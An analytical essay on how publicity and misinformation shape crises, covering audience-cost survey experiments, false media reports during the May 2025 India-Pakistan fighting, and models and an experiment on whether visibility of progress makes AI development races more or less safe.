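Everyone in a survey experiment learns about the broken threat from a neutral narrator. If only half of real voters noticed it, Tomz's 16-point effect would fall to 8 points. Real voters also get a great deal of other information alongside news of a retreat. Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, found no evidence that using a hypothetical situation substantively changes results, but adding detail to the story made the effects smaller. However, the stories in these experiments also leave out attacks on the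 president by opposition leaders and rival newspapers, so the effect of a real retreat could be smaller or larger than the experiments indicate.

Most of the evidence also comes from Americans, and *To War or Not to War* (2025) notes that they may have no direct connection to the dispute in the story. The experiments in China and Japan partly address this problem, and some use real disputes. But they still record what people tell a researcher, not whether those people later vote or protest.

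Leaders may not make decisions the way survey respondents do, but the gap is probably smaller than many scholars think. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens and concluded that political scientists overstate the gap. But leaders decide with advisers, and Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues (2025), in *Diplomacy by Committee*, found that groups start with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals do and revise them less when new information arrives. A cabinet that begins a crisis expecting a resolute adversary may therefore be slow to change its view after a conciliatory signal, whether it comes from a newspaper or an ambassador.

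Leaders also respond to what they believe the public thinks, which can be wrong. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public between 2004 and 2024. The elites consistently overestimated how isolationist the public was. An experiment that measures what voters would punish can therefore miss what a leader fears they would punish, and archives are better evidence of those fears.

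The sceptics' claim that audiences punish compromise has the best experimental support. That support is mostly for retreats from explicit threats or under foreign pressure, and leaders can often reduce the punishment by giving a good reason. The amplification claim has some support from the experts Chubb surveyed, although the public anger they read about came from a country with a controlled press. The misreading claim has the least support, because none of these experiments made people work out a government's position from conflicting statements. Researchers could test it by giving one group a rival's official statements and another group the same statements mixed with hostile editorials and opposition speeches, then comparing both groups' estimates with what that government did.

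## India and Pakistan: crises under live television and social media

Survey experiments give respondents a neutral account of a crisis, but Indian television viewers did not get one when India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. On the night of 8 May, channels falsely reported that the Indian navy had destroyed Pakistan's main port, that Pakistan's capital had fallen, and that its army chief was under arrest in a coup. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and if live coverage can push leaders into escalating, the effect should be visible in a crisis like this one.

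### From Pahalgam to the ceasefire

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist spot in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of organising the attack. Pakistan denied this and suggested that India had staged the attack. Within two days India suspended the treaty that divides the Indus rivers between the two countries, and Pakistan closed its airspace to Indian aircraft and stopped trade, according to the chronology in McClafferty's *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (2026).

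Shortly after one in the morning on 7 May, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that it said were terrorist camps. It did not strike military bases, and it called the operation "focused, measured, and non-escalatory". Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian jets in response, and India would not say whether it had lost any. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), a day-by-day review of the evidence, finds support for up to four losses.

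That night Pakistan appears to have sent waves of drones into northern and western India, though its spokesmen denied it. India responded on the morning of 8 May by attacking Pakistani air defences, including a radar in Lahore, and the two sides exchanged similar attacks the next night. In the early hours of 10 May India hit at least eleven sites, most of them air bases, and Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, called Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, and Pakistani officers tried to reach their Indian counterparts on a military hotline. The two sides agreed a ceasefire at 3.30 that afternoon, Indian time, by which point fewer than 200 people had died.

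Both governments tried to control what people could see online. India blocked more than a dozen Pakistani YouTube channels after Pahalgam. During the fighting it ordered X to block about 8,000 accounts, as the American journalism review CJR (2025) reported. It also blocked The Wire, an independent Indian news site, until the site removed an article about Pakistan's claim to have shot down a French-made jet. The claim was probably true, and CNN's website still carried the same information. Pakistan had long banned Indian news sites, but it now lifted its ban on X, apparently so that its citizens could argue its case abroad.

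### The false reports

For *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (2025), Khan, Raj and Khan of the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, an American think tank, collected 1,200 posts about the fighting. They name many of the outlets that carried false stories. *Op Sindoor* (2025), by the Indian fact-checking site Alt News, examines official corrections and is named after India's Operation Sindoor. The table combines findings from both with the Stimson Center's account, and includes two falsehoods from Pakistani officials.

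| False report | Who issued or carried it | Correction | Evidence that it affected a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian navy destroyed Karachi port, 8–9 May | Aaj Tak, Zee News, India Today, ABP News and others | Port authority denied it at about 8.40 the next morning | One disputed phone call |
| Coup in Pakistan, army chief arrested, 9 May | WhatsApp and X, then Zee News and others | Munir was on the phone to Rubio about a day later | None |
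| Indian forces took Islamabad, 8–9 May | Zee News, News18 India and others | No credible source ever confirmed it | None |
| Suicide attack on an Indian army base at Rajouri | Aaj Tak, ABP News and others | Indian government denied it on 8 May | None |
| Teacher killed by shelling in Poonch was a terrorist | Republic, News18, Zee News and others | Local police promptly denied it | None |
| Pakistan had sent no drones, 8–9 May | Pakistan's military spokesmen | India described the attacks on 8 May, but Pakistan kept denying them | Some private calls for retaliation |
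| India had fired missiles at its own city of Amritsar, 10 May | Pakistan's chief military spokesman | No evidence has appeared | Possibly a pretext for Pakistan's own missiles |

The false story about strikes on Karachi port spread with unrelated pictures, including one from a 2023 naval exercise and another from a 2020 Israeli air strike on Gaza. Alt News' *The fictional strikes on the Karachi port* could not establish whether the channels took such pictures from social media or social media users took them from the channels. Kiren Rijiju, an Indian government minister, also shared the claim. Global Voices noted that some channels apologised after fact-checkers exposed the story.

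The origin of the coup story is disputed. The Washington Post reported that an Indian journalist received it shortly after midnight on 9 May, in a WhatsApp message from Prasar Bharati, the state-owned broadcaster. The journalist posted it on X, and major networks soon broadcast it, according to Geo News' *Washington Post examines disinformation in Indian media amid war with Pakistan*. Prasar Bharati says that it investigated and that nobody there sent such a message (Storyboard18, *Prasar Bharati rebuts Washington Post's false coup claim, demands apology*). If the Post is right, a major falsehood of the crisis started with a public body, and commercial television only amplified it.

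The Indian government could correct a story quickly when it wanted to. According to Newslaundry's *Zubair vs the fake news machine* (2025), its fact-checking unit explained at 5.45 pm on the first day of fighting that a video of a supposedly downed jet showed a crash from February. But Alt News counted 68 corrections by the unit between 7 and 16 May, only two of which concerned media outlets. Those two dealt with a supposed closure of the Delhi–Mumbai air route and supposed explosions at Jaipur airport. The unit did not correct the false reports that Karachi had been destroyed. It seems to have corrected stories that might frighten Indians but not stories that pleased them.

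Corrections on X were also patchy. Khan and colleagues examined 437 misleading posts and found that only 73 had Community Notes, which are corrections written by users. An artificial image of a ruined stadium in Rawalpindi had 9.6 million views and no note. The researchers looked for falsehoods, so their sample doesn't show how much of what people read was false.

### Whether leaders acted on them

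Most of these stories concerned places that one of the governments could check for itself. Pakistan's leaders, for example, could find out whether Karachi had been destroyed without relying on Indian television. Governments mistaking media noise for official policy therefore explains little here. At most, the Karachi story could have suggested to Pakistan's leaders what India was planning.

The one report of such a fear comes from a journalist close to the Indian government, who wrote that the danger of an imminent attack on Karachi port came up in a call involving Pakistan's director of military operations at 10.38 am on 10 May. The Stimson Center notes that the official Indian timeline omits the call. The Indian navy said it had prepared a strike on the city, according to South Asian Voices (2025), so Pakistan had better grounds for worry than television coverage. If the fear had any effect,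 it probably made Pakistan more eager to stop fighting, since its officers were already seeking a ceasefire.

Both governments gave military reasons for escalating. India's air operations chief said that the strikes of 10 May answered "relentless attacks" by Pakistani drones. Pakistan's foreign minister said that the attack on Nur Khan air base, close to the capital, "left us with no option but to retaliate" (quoted by BusinessWorld). His account is doubtful, because India seems to have intercepted a Pakistani ballistic missile more than two hours before India hit Nur Khan. These statements prove little, since leaders are unlikely to admit that a television rumour influenced them. But two nights of drone attacks are enough to explain India's strikes without the rumours.

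McClafferty interviewed 30 Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials and concluded that both sides escalated mainly by deliberate choice. Several said there were so many contradictory reports that it was hard to tell which were authentic. She argued that disinformation could have accelerated an unintended escalation, but found that none took place. Her interviewees were not making the decisions, so they may have missed pressures that ministers felt. They did think that elections in India and the leaders' own belligerent language made the public more likely to expect force.

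The timing also gives only limited support to the view that open media make crises worse. India chose to use force before the worst of the television coverage. Its heaviest strikes came about a day after the false reports, which is consistent with pressure from the channels, but they also followed the second night of drones. India then agreed to stop that same afternoon, although viewers had been hearing that Pakistan was close to collapse. If the television audience had been forcing the government to continue, stopping should have been much harder.

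The falsehood with the clearest link to pressure for retaliation was the Pakistani military's denial that it had carried out the drone attack of 7–8 May. Because of this denial, Pakistanis saw India's reply the next morning as new, unprovoked aggression. Some members of the Pakistani elite complained privately that day that their government should already have hit back. It is not known whether their complaints influenced the commanders, but the episode is a reason not to assume that official statements are reliable and other sources are not.

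In *A Live-Streamed Crisis*, Ruhee Neog, who directs an Indian research institute, describes relying only on official Indian briefings while monitoring what came from the Pakistani establishment. She also noticed that many respected colleagues had gone quiet. Her account partly supports the hope that specialists learn to ignore noise. But a specialist who had trusted the Pakistani spokesmen would have got the sequence of attacks wrong. Neog worries that losing control of information can confuse a state's signals, though she sees no evidence that either government lost that control.

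Many commentators go further. Joyojeet Pal, who studies social media and politics, warned that online nationalism can force politicians into aggressive decisions (reported by Hindi (2025) in *Pal*). Tech Policy Press' *The information crisis that brought India and Pakistan to the brink* argues that false narratives embolden military responses and close off diplomatic exits. Its examples, which trace video clips from social media into newsrooms and back, are good evidence of how falsehoods circulate, but the effect on military decisions is an inference.

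Testing the inference would require a record of public reactions as detailed as the record of the fighting. The political scientist Thomas Zeitzoff built one for the 2012 war between Israel and Hamas in Gaza. His paper *Does Social Media Influence Conflict?* tracks each side's military actions and its support from international audiences on social media during each of the conflict's 179 hours. It finds that shifts in support tended to reduce the intensity of the fighting, particularly on Israel's side, and had a larger effect than the United States, Egypt or the United Nations.

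Online attention can therefore restrain a government, although most commentators on May 2025 feared the opposite. But Zeitzoff measured foreign audiences, who could offer or withdraw sympathy. Indian channels were broadcasting mainly to Indians, as the co-founder of Alt News observed in the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* (2025). A domestic audience that wants victory may well push a government to escalate. An hourly record of May 2025 would at least show whether surges of anger tended to come before or after strikes.

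### Balakot and the satellite pictures

The two countries had gone through a smaller crisis in 2019. On 14 February a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir. India bombed what it called a terrorist training camp at Balakot, inside Pakistan, and claimed to have killed about 300 militants. Pakistan retaliated with its own airstrikes. The crisis ended soon afterwards, and both governments claimed victory.

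Reuters then compared satellite photographs of the Balakot site with one from April 2018 and found the buildings virtually unchanged. The pictures appeared in early March, after the two air forces had stopped fighting, so they cannot have calmed the crisis. If they had come out earlier, they might have made it worse, because the Indian government would have been under pressure to strike again after visibly missing. Other facts took longer to emerge, and the Indian air force chief did not call the shooting down of one of India's own helicopters a "big mistake" until October.

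India seems to have learned from the embarrassment. On 7 May 2025 officials showed reporters pictures of the damage within hours of the strikes. The managing editor of BOOM, another Indian fact-checking site, told the Reuters Institute that this "somehow satisfied Indian audiences", who at first felt little need to make things up. He said falsehoods on the Indian side surged a day later, when the government was giving the channels less information than they wanted. This is one editor's impression, but it suggests that prompt, checkable evidence can calm a government's own public for a while. After the strikes of 10 May, the air force released satellite images of nine of its eleven targets.

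Independent imagery again came late. The Washington Post and the New York Times published their analyses of the bombed air bases on 14 May, four days after the ceasefire. The images showed limited damage in Pakistan, and nobody has found images that support Pakistan's claim of "major damages" at 15 Indian bases. The effects of the small warheads on Pakistan's drones may not be visible from space, and cyberattacks leave even less to photograph. Outsiders depend heavily on news reports to judge cyberattacks, and *If it bleeps it leads* (2024), in the Journal of Peace Research, examines the connection between that coverage and misperception.

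Foreign reporters worked faster than the satellite analysts. On 7 May, Reuters cited local officials who said three jets had crashed in Indian-administered Kashmir, and two days later the Washington Post identified two wrecks as types that Pakistan does not fly. If accurate news of a success helps a government to stop, Pakistan could have stopped on 7 May by telling its public that it had already punished India for the attack. The Stimson Center thinks the crisis might then have ended in a day, but that Pakistan's leaders judged the downed jets insufficient to deter India. The crisis continued despite accurate reporting because the two sides disagreed about how much retaliation was enough.

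### Two victories

Both governments eventually stopped, and each said it had won. India pointed to its strikes deep inside Pakistan, and Pakistan pointed to the Indian jets it said it had shot down and to a deterrent it said had held. It is easier for both sides to look like the winner when the facts are unclear, which would be an argument for less transparency in a crisis.

The timing gives some support for this. Most of the crucial calls on 10 May took place before either military could have finished assessing the damage. The Stimson Center suggests that Pakistan's commanders may have felt they had restored deterrence just by launching their missiles, without knowing how few had hit anything. Because India said nothing about its jets, its leaders also didn't have to explain a loss to an angry public while they decided whether to continue.

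However, McClafferty finds no evidence that such face-saving stories were decisive in calming the 2025 crisis. American pressure, the harm that further fighting would do and fear of nuclear war all gave the governments reason to stop. It is also unclear whether the false television reports made stopping easier. A viewer who believed that Karachi was in ruins might have been content with a ceasefire or wondered why India was giving up when it was winning.

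The ambiguity could also make the next crisis more dangerous. India believes it has shown that it can strike Pakistan without provoking a nuclear response, and Pakistan believes it has shown that it can match such strikes. If both are too confident, each may take greater risks. One of McClafferty's interviewees predicted that the next confrontation would start where the two countries had left off on 10 May.

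### Freedom, censorship and ratings

India has hundreds of competing news outlets, so its television coverage may seem to show how a free press behaves in a crisis. The government's public statements were milder than the channels' coverage. Its home ministry warned broadcasters that dramatised coverage could desensitise citizens and hamper emergency services. The Network of Women in Media, a group of Indian journalists, complained that several outlets had ignored official corrections. Indian television also falsely reported the capture of Islamabad, which a state monopoly broadcasting only the government's briefings would probably not have done.

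But media are not free if the state can punish them for their reporting. The campaign group Reporters Without Borders had ranked India 151st and Pakistan 158th of 180 countries and territories for press freedom that spring. It said that businesses close to Prime Minister Narendra Modi had turned once-independent outlets into lapdogs. Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* reports that an Indian security official anonymously told the Washington Post that spreading falsehoods was a deliberate tactic that had backfired. Pakistan's military, which its press scrutinizes even less, also issued false statements. Crises between India and Pakistan are therefore weak evidence about crises between two countries with free media. Both countries are closer to the partial press freedom that Snyder and Ballentine thought most dangerous.

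South Asian Voices blames censorship for letting propaganda go unchallenged. India blocked The Wire over a report that was probably accurate, while channels that had fabricated reports of Islamabad's fall stayed on the air. Police in Indian-administered Kashmir arrested a journalist for his posts. Small independent organisations such as Alt News and BOOM did much of the work of correcting false reports, which they could do only because they had some freedom to publish. The argument explains well why the falsehoods lasted, but less well why channels made them up, since no censor required them to.

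Competition for viewers is one reason channels air unverified reports. BOOM's managing editor, who used to work in television, said that channels come under pressure from "millions of voyeuristic audiences", and that anchors now read out items from their own phones that an editor would once have checked. A consulting editor at Times Now Navbharat defended the coverage, saying that an anchor who gets breaking news live on air has no time to verify it. The ruling party posted his defence on its official X account, which gave the channels political support.

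The stories offer a rough way to separate the two influences. Channels reported a suicide attack on an Indian army base and explosions at Jaipur airport, which officials had to deny. They probably ran those stories to attract attention, since they had little reason to run them to please the government. But the desire for attention doesn't explain why foreign news organisations did most to establish the loss of India's most modern fighter jets, a story that should have drawn many viewers. Indian editors may have feared the government, as they had reason to after The Wire's treatment, or they may have expected viewers to switch off bad news. Comparing channels with different owners but similar audiences could help to distinguish these motives.

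Legal action over false reporting came too late to affect coverage of the four days of fighting. On 28 June, seven weeks after the ceasefire, a court in Poonch ordered the police to open a case against News18 and Zee News for calling the dead teacher a terrorist. His family has also sued for damages. Channels that expect such cases might check their facts in the next crisis.

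## Models and experiments on visible AI progress

Rivals in a military crisis most want to know each other's resolve, while rivals racing to develop a dangerous technology want to know how close the other is to finishing. An early model of such a race implied that everyone would be safer not knowing. Later models produce different results, mainly because their assumptions differ about how much a small lead matters and whether rivals can respond to each other.

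### The first warning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70 per cent chance that its AI works and a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. The model also includes enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

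Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, and one leads by 0.3. If the leader keeps its safety at 0.8, the other team will cut its own to just under 0.5 to win, because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader is secure only if it cuts its safety to 0.3, since the other team would then have to give up safety completely to win. A lead of 0.3 therefore brings a 70 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

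Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 3. The model's formulas then give a 30 per cent chance of disaster if both teams know both capabilities, 15 per cent if each knows only its own, and zero if neither knows even its own. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety when it is weak, so a reckless team wins only if both are weak. When both capabilities are known, two strong teams also cut safety if their capabilities are close. When neither is known, the teams don't cut safety because the added risk outweighs the better chance of winning.

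Armstrong and colleagues called this "the curse of too much information". But with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, they found that the chance of disaster is lower when both teams know everything (42 per cent) than when each knows only its own capability (56 per cent). In a footnote, they add that secrecy can hinder the trust needed for an agreement between teams.

They thought complete ignorance was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers did not know how hard AI would be or which approach would work. AI companies now test their own models constantly, so the useful comparison is between knowing only one's own progress and knowing the rival's as well.

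### When small leads decide the race

In that model, even the slightest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the three information settings and the trade-off between safety and speed, but they gave luck a role. Two states compete, and each one's performance, *k*, is its capability minus its safety level. The first state's chance of winning is

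e^(*mk*₁) ÷ (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where e is about 2.718 and *m* is the race's "decisiveness", meaning how much a small lead in performance matters. At *m* = 0 the result is pure luck. If the two states' performance levels are 0.6 and 0.5, the leader wins 55 per cent of the time at *m* = 2 and 88 per cent at *m* = 20.

Whether a state gains by cutting safety depends on decisiveness, *m*. Suppose two equally capable states have an enmity of 0.9 and both start with a safety level of 0.8. If a state's own success is worth 1 and a disaster 0, each has an expected payoff of 0.44. A state that cuts its safety to 0.7 gains a lead of 0.1. At *m* = 2, its expected payoff falls to 0.42, so it does better not to cut, and both states end up choosing complete safety. At *m* = 20, its expected payoff rises to 0.63. The other state has the same incentive, and they keep undercutting each other until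 both have a safety level of about 0.11, which means an 89 per cent chance of disaster.

By contrast, if one state leads by 1 at *m* = 20 and both know it, the leader can choose complete safety and still win about 95 per cent of the time. The laggard cuts its safety to about 0.15, since its caution matters only if it wins. But it wins so rarely that the overall chance of disaster is about 4 per cent. This race becomes safer when the states learn that they are far apart, mainly because the leader can then be more cautious.

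Under secrecy, two strong states that are close in capability do not know it, so they have less reason to abandon safety. But a strong state that cannot see how weak its rival is may cut safety unnecessarily. Which effect matters more depends on decisiveness, meaning how much capability rather than luck determines the winner. As luck becomes more important, rivals who know they are close quickly become more careful, because a small lead is no longer worth much, while states that know only their own capability adjust more slowly.

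Public information is therefore more dangerous only when small leads decide the race. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with an enmity of 0.9, it becomes more dangerous once *m* passes 6, the value at which a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time. Even above that point, visibility may add little danger. If the slightest lead always wins in the same example, the chance of disaster under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas is about 49 per cent whether or not rivals can see each other's capabilities.

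Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviets to have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented much of this build-up. But Khrushchev's boast was public, and American officials could not easily check it. In these models, "public information" means that each side knows the truth about the other, which a public statement cannot guarantee.

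The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 was a genuine achievement that anyone could observe, and it showed Americans that the Soviet Union was at least level with them. President Eisenhower, who had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, then gave it priority. This was the opposite of the effect openness is supposed to have. Both examples fit the model but do not test it, because the paper has only one case for each combination of information and gap, chosen to illustrate it.

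According to the paper, openness helps early in a race, when nobody knows which efforts will succeed, and secrecy is safer near the end. Early estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long building one would take.

In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote that experts thought human-level AI was still decades away, which on their argument favoured openness. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that many people now expect it within a decade and that a few think it has already arrived. If the AI race becomes more decisive towards the end, the 2023 model now gives openness less support than it did then. But scholars disagree about whether it does. Some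 think the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the world, while others expect spying to erase any lead quickly.

### Racing, pacing and hidden models

Both models let each side choose its safety level only once, so neither side can slow down on condition that the other does too, or speed up after the other cheats. Fudenberg and Koh published *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* in September 2026, as the heads of several AI companies were calling for slower development. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, so each can respond to the other in both ways. They can race, developing as fast as possible, or pace, holding development to a speed that safety work can match.

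Safety research in this model advances at a steady rate, more slowly than a firm can develop AI at full speed. There is no risk of disaster while safety research can handle the most advanced AI. Once AI goes beyond that point, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

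Suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's profit at a rate of 30 per cent a year and lowers its rival's at 20 per cent. Safety research moves at half of full speed, firms discount future profits at 15 per cent a year, and the risk of disaster is 6 per cent a year once AI is ahead of safety research. Each firm is worth 10 times its current annual profit if both pace forever, but only 9.1 times if both race. Both firms therefore prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing, but each would like to race while the other paces.

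If a firm can see at once that its rival has started racing, it can race too. The firm that started the race then gets a payoff of 9.1 instead of 10, so it has no reason to start one. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat can sustain pacing for as long as both firms prefer pacing to a race.

Companies develop models internally before outsiders see them, so a firm can race in secret. Once its rival finds out, both move at full speed and the rival cannot close the gap. In the example, cheating is worth 9.5 if the rival finds out after six months and 10.9 if it finds out after two years. The break-even point is about one year, so pacing can last only if internal progress becomes visible sooner than that.

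The permitted delay depends on how dangerous the technology is:

| Risk of disaster once AI outruns safety | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | None: firms race even if they see everything at once |
| 6% a year | About 1 year |
| 10% a year | Almost 6 years |
| 15% a year or more | Any delay |

Visibility therefore matters only at intermediate levels of risk. Both firms do better by racing if the danger is small, and neither wants to race, even unobserved, if the danger is great enough.

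Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before they release a model. They suggest giving an outside evaluator access to the firms' internal research, and mention METR, which assesses advanced AI models. Such disclosure would make pacing possible but would not guarantee it. However short the delay, there is also an equilibrium in which each firm races because it expects the other to, and seeing its rival race would only confirm that expectation.

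The model probably understates the harm secrecy can do, because it assumes that AI is dangerous only after release. If an unreleased system can cause a disaster while still inside the company that built it, hidden development gives the developer a lead but also endangers the rival.

This paper favours disclosure, which Armstrong and colleagues warned against. The conclusions differ largely because firms in the newer model keep making choices, so they can use information about a rival to respond to a breach, and the prospect of a response deters breaches. In the older model, a team that learns its rival is close can use that information only to cut its own safety.

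In Armstrong's model, teams compete for a single prize, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms share a market that goes on indefinitely. If one company could win so completely that its rival could no longer respond, the threat of future racing would deter less as that moment approached. Disclosure should therefore help most while both sides expect to compete for years, and least when one of them thinks it is about to win for good.

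An earlier paper by the same economists, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026), identifies a different problem. In its model, a firm that stops cannot restart, and its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. If news travels slowly enough, both firms may keep going until disaster strikes. If it travels fast, they stop soon after the point where stopping together becomes worthwhile. This result assumes that each firm is sure its rival is rational.

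If a firm suspects that its rival would never stop, faster news can make disaster more likely. It makes each firm more willing to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. In one of the paper's examples, each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. The firms can still stop together when news is very slow. As news becomes faster, they no longer can, and disaster becomes certain. They can stop together again only when news arrives, on average, in about half the time that racing would take to end in disaster.

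With the paper's numbers, faster news has this perverse effect only if each firm thinks there is between about a 7 and 12 per cent chance that its rival is rational. This range is narrow, so the result gives little general support for secrecy. It does suggest that slightly better monitoring may not be enough between firms that deeply distrust each other.

### An experiment with a visible race

Experiments could show whether people behave as these models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more immediately. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 units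 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6.

The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the version of the game.

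Two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each in a game of nine rounds, the expected length. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 if the maximum risk was 10 per cent, but only 27 if it was 60 per cent and 7 if it was 90 per cent. Choosing Unsafe was tempting because a single extra Unsafe move could win the whole prize.

The main analysis covers 338 people from the second round onwards. They chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time at both 60 and 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60. A separate gambling task that measured people's appetite for risk did not predict who would choose Unsafe. The drop from 64 to 56 per cent is weaker evidence, because the researchers added the 10 per cent version later, and 69 per cent of its players were South African,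 compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version.

The rival's previous move was the strongest predictor of an Unsafe choice. In one of the statistical models, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high after the rival had done so. A player otherwise equally likely to choose either option would then have about a 70 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han found this in an exploratory analysis and caution that it does not prove that one player's move caused the other's.

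The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimates were slightly in the opposite direction. Players also reached their positions through their own choices, not random assignment, so those behind may have differed in other ways.

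After each round of the experiment, every player could see the rival's move, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. No comparison group played without this information, so the experiment does not test whether visibility made players more reckless or more cautious. Players tended to copy a rival's last move, which is compatible with either effect because they could see Safe moves as well as Unsafe ones.

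A simple extension would hide the rival's progress from half of the pairs until the end. The model of Armstrong and colleagues suggests that visibility would make closely matched pairs less safe, while the September model suggests that it could help them restrain each other. The setback would also need to hurt both players, because fear of a shared disaster makes restraint attractive in the September model. In the present game, only a winner can suffer a setback. The race was also extremely decisive, because half a step was enough to take the whole prize, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect visibility to do most harm in such races. A fair test should include a version in which small leads matter less.

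### What the models and the experiment omit

All of this research treats each competitor as a single decision-maker that interprets what it sees correctly, even if the news arrives late. Real rivals have to judge AI progress from test scores, product launches and claims by interested parties. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that current measures of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. They expect different parties to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power.

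A mistake of this kind can turn one of the safest situations in the model into one of the most dangerous. In the earlier example with *m* = 20, a state that led by 1 could choose complete safety, and the chance of disaster was about 4 per cent. If the weaker state's exaggerated test results convinced the leader that its rival had caught up, the leader would cut its safety to about 0.11. It would then almost certainly win, with an 89 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

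Misreading would also weaken an arrangement to pace. Suppose that, in the example with a 6 per cent annual risk, on average once every twenty years a false report convinces the firms that someone has cheated, and both then race. Pacing would be worth about 9.7 times current profit instead of 10, and the longest delay the arrangement could survive would fall from a year to roughly eight months.

These models also leave out voters, politicians and journalists. Publicity changes only what competitors know, whereas in models of crisis bargaining it changes what leaders can do without political damage. A government that slows down AI development might be accused of letting a rival win, especially after the rival has announced an impressive result. Publicity could also support restraint, since voters may punish a leader who breaks a promise to hold back, as Quek found for promises to stay out of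 a conflict. Journalists might expose secret development and so shorten the delay in detection that makes cheating attractive, or they might spread the exaggerated claims that make a competitor panic. The models give no way to tell which of these effects would be larger.

The case for disclosure in Fudenberg and Koh requires each firm to find out soon enough that the other is racing. The public doesn't need to learn anything, so an evaluator whom both firms trusted could tell them this in confidence.

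## How rivals and publics have read AI disclosures

American and Chinese AI developers have learned about each other's progress mainly from product releases, company reports and the press. Politicians, investors and the public have read the same material. Some readers have wanted to speed up development, restrict the rival or negotiate, while others have dismissed what they read as marketing. Newspaper commentary is not government policy, though, and a reaction that follows a disclosure may have other causes.

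### DeepSeek and the "Sputnik moment"

In late January 2025 the Chinese startup DeepSeek released R1, a language model competitive with American ones that had needed far less computing power than people assumed its rivals used. Within days Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the US Senate, told the chamber that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua celebrated an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China ahead. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares these statements with what officials and internet users in both countries wrote over the following months.

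DeepSeek had trained R1 on chips that the American company Nvidia had weakened so that it could legally sell them to China. A committee of the House of Representatives accused Nvidia of skirting export controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhua thought R1 showed that the controls had failed and only forced Chinese companies to innovate. Investors worried that efficient models would need fewer chips, and on 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. American officials, by contrast, responded to R1 by calling for more energy and faster construction of data centres.

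Washington reacted to R1 partly by speeding up and partly by restricting, but both policies were older than the model. The United States already limited chip sales to China, and investors already believed that better AI required ever more computing power. Liu and Widder argue that people use talk of a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite those measures as proof that there is a race. Their evidence, drawn from public writing, shows how officials defended their policies after R1, but not what they would have done without it.

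Some unofficial commentary was more sober than the official commentary. On Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, engineers who cheered DeepSeek also noted that it still depended on Nvidia's software. An American who read their posts would have had less reason for alarm than one who read only Xinhua. This slightly supports the optimists, who expect a rival to learn more from many sources than from one.

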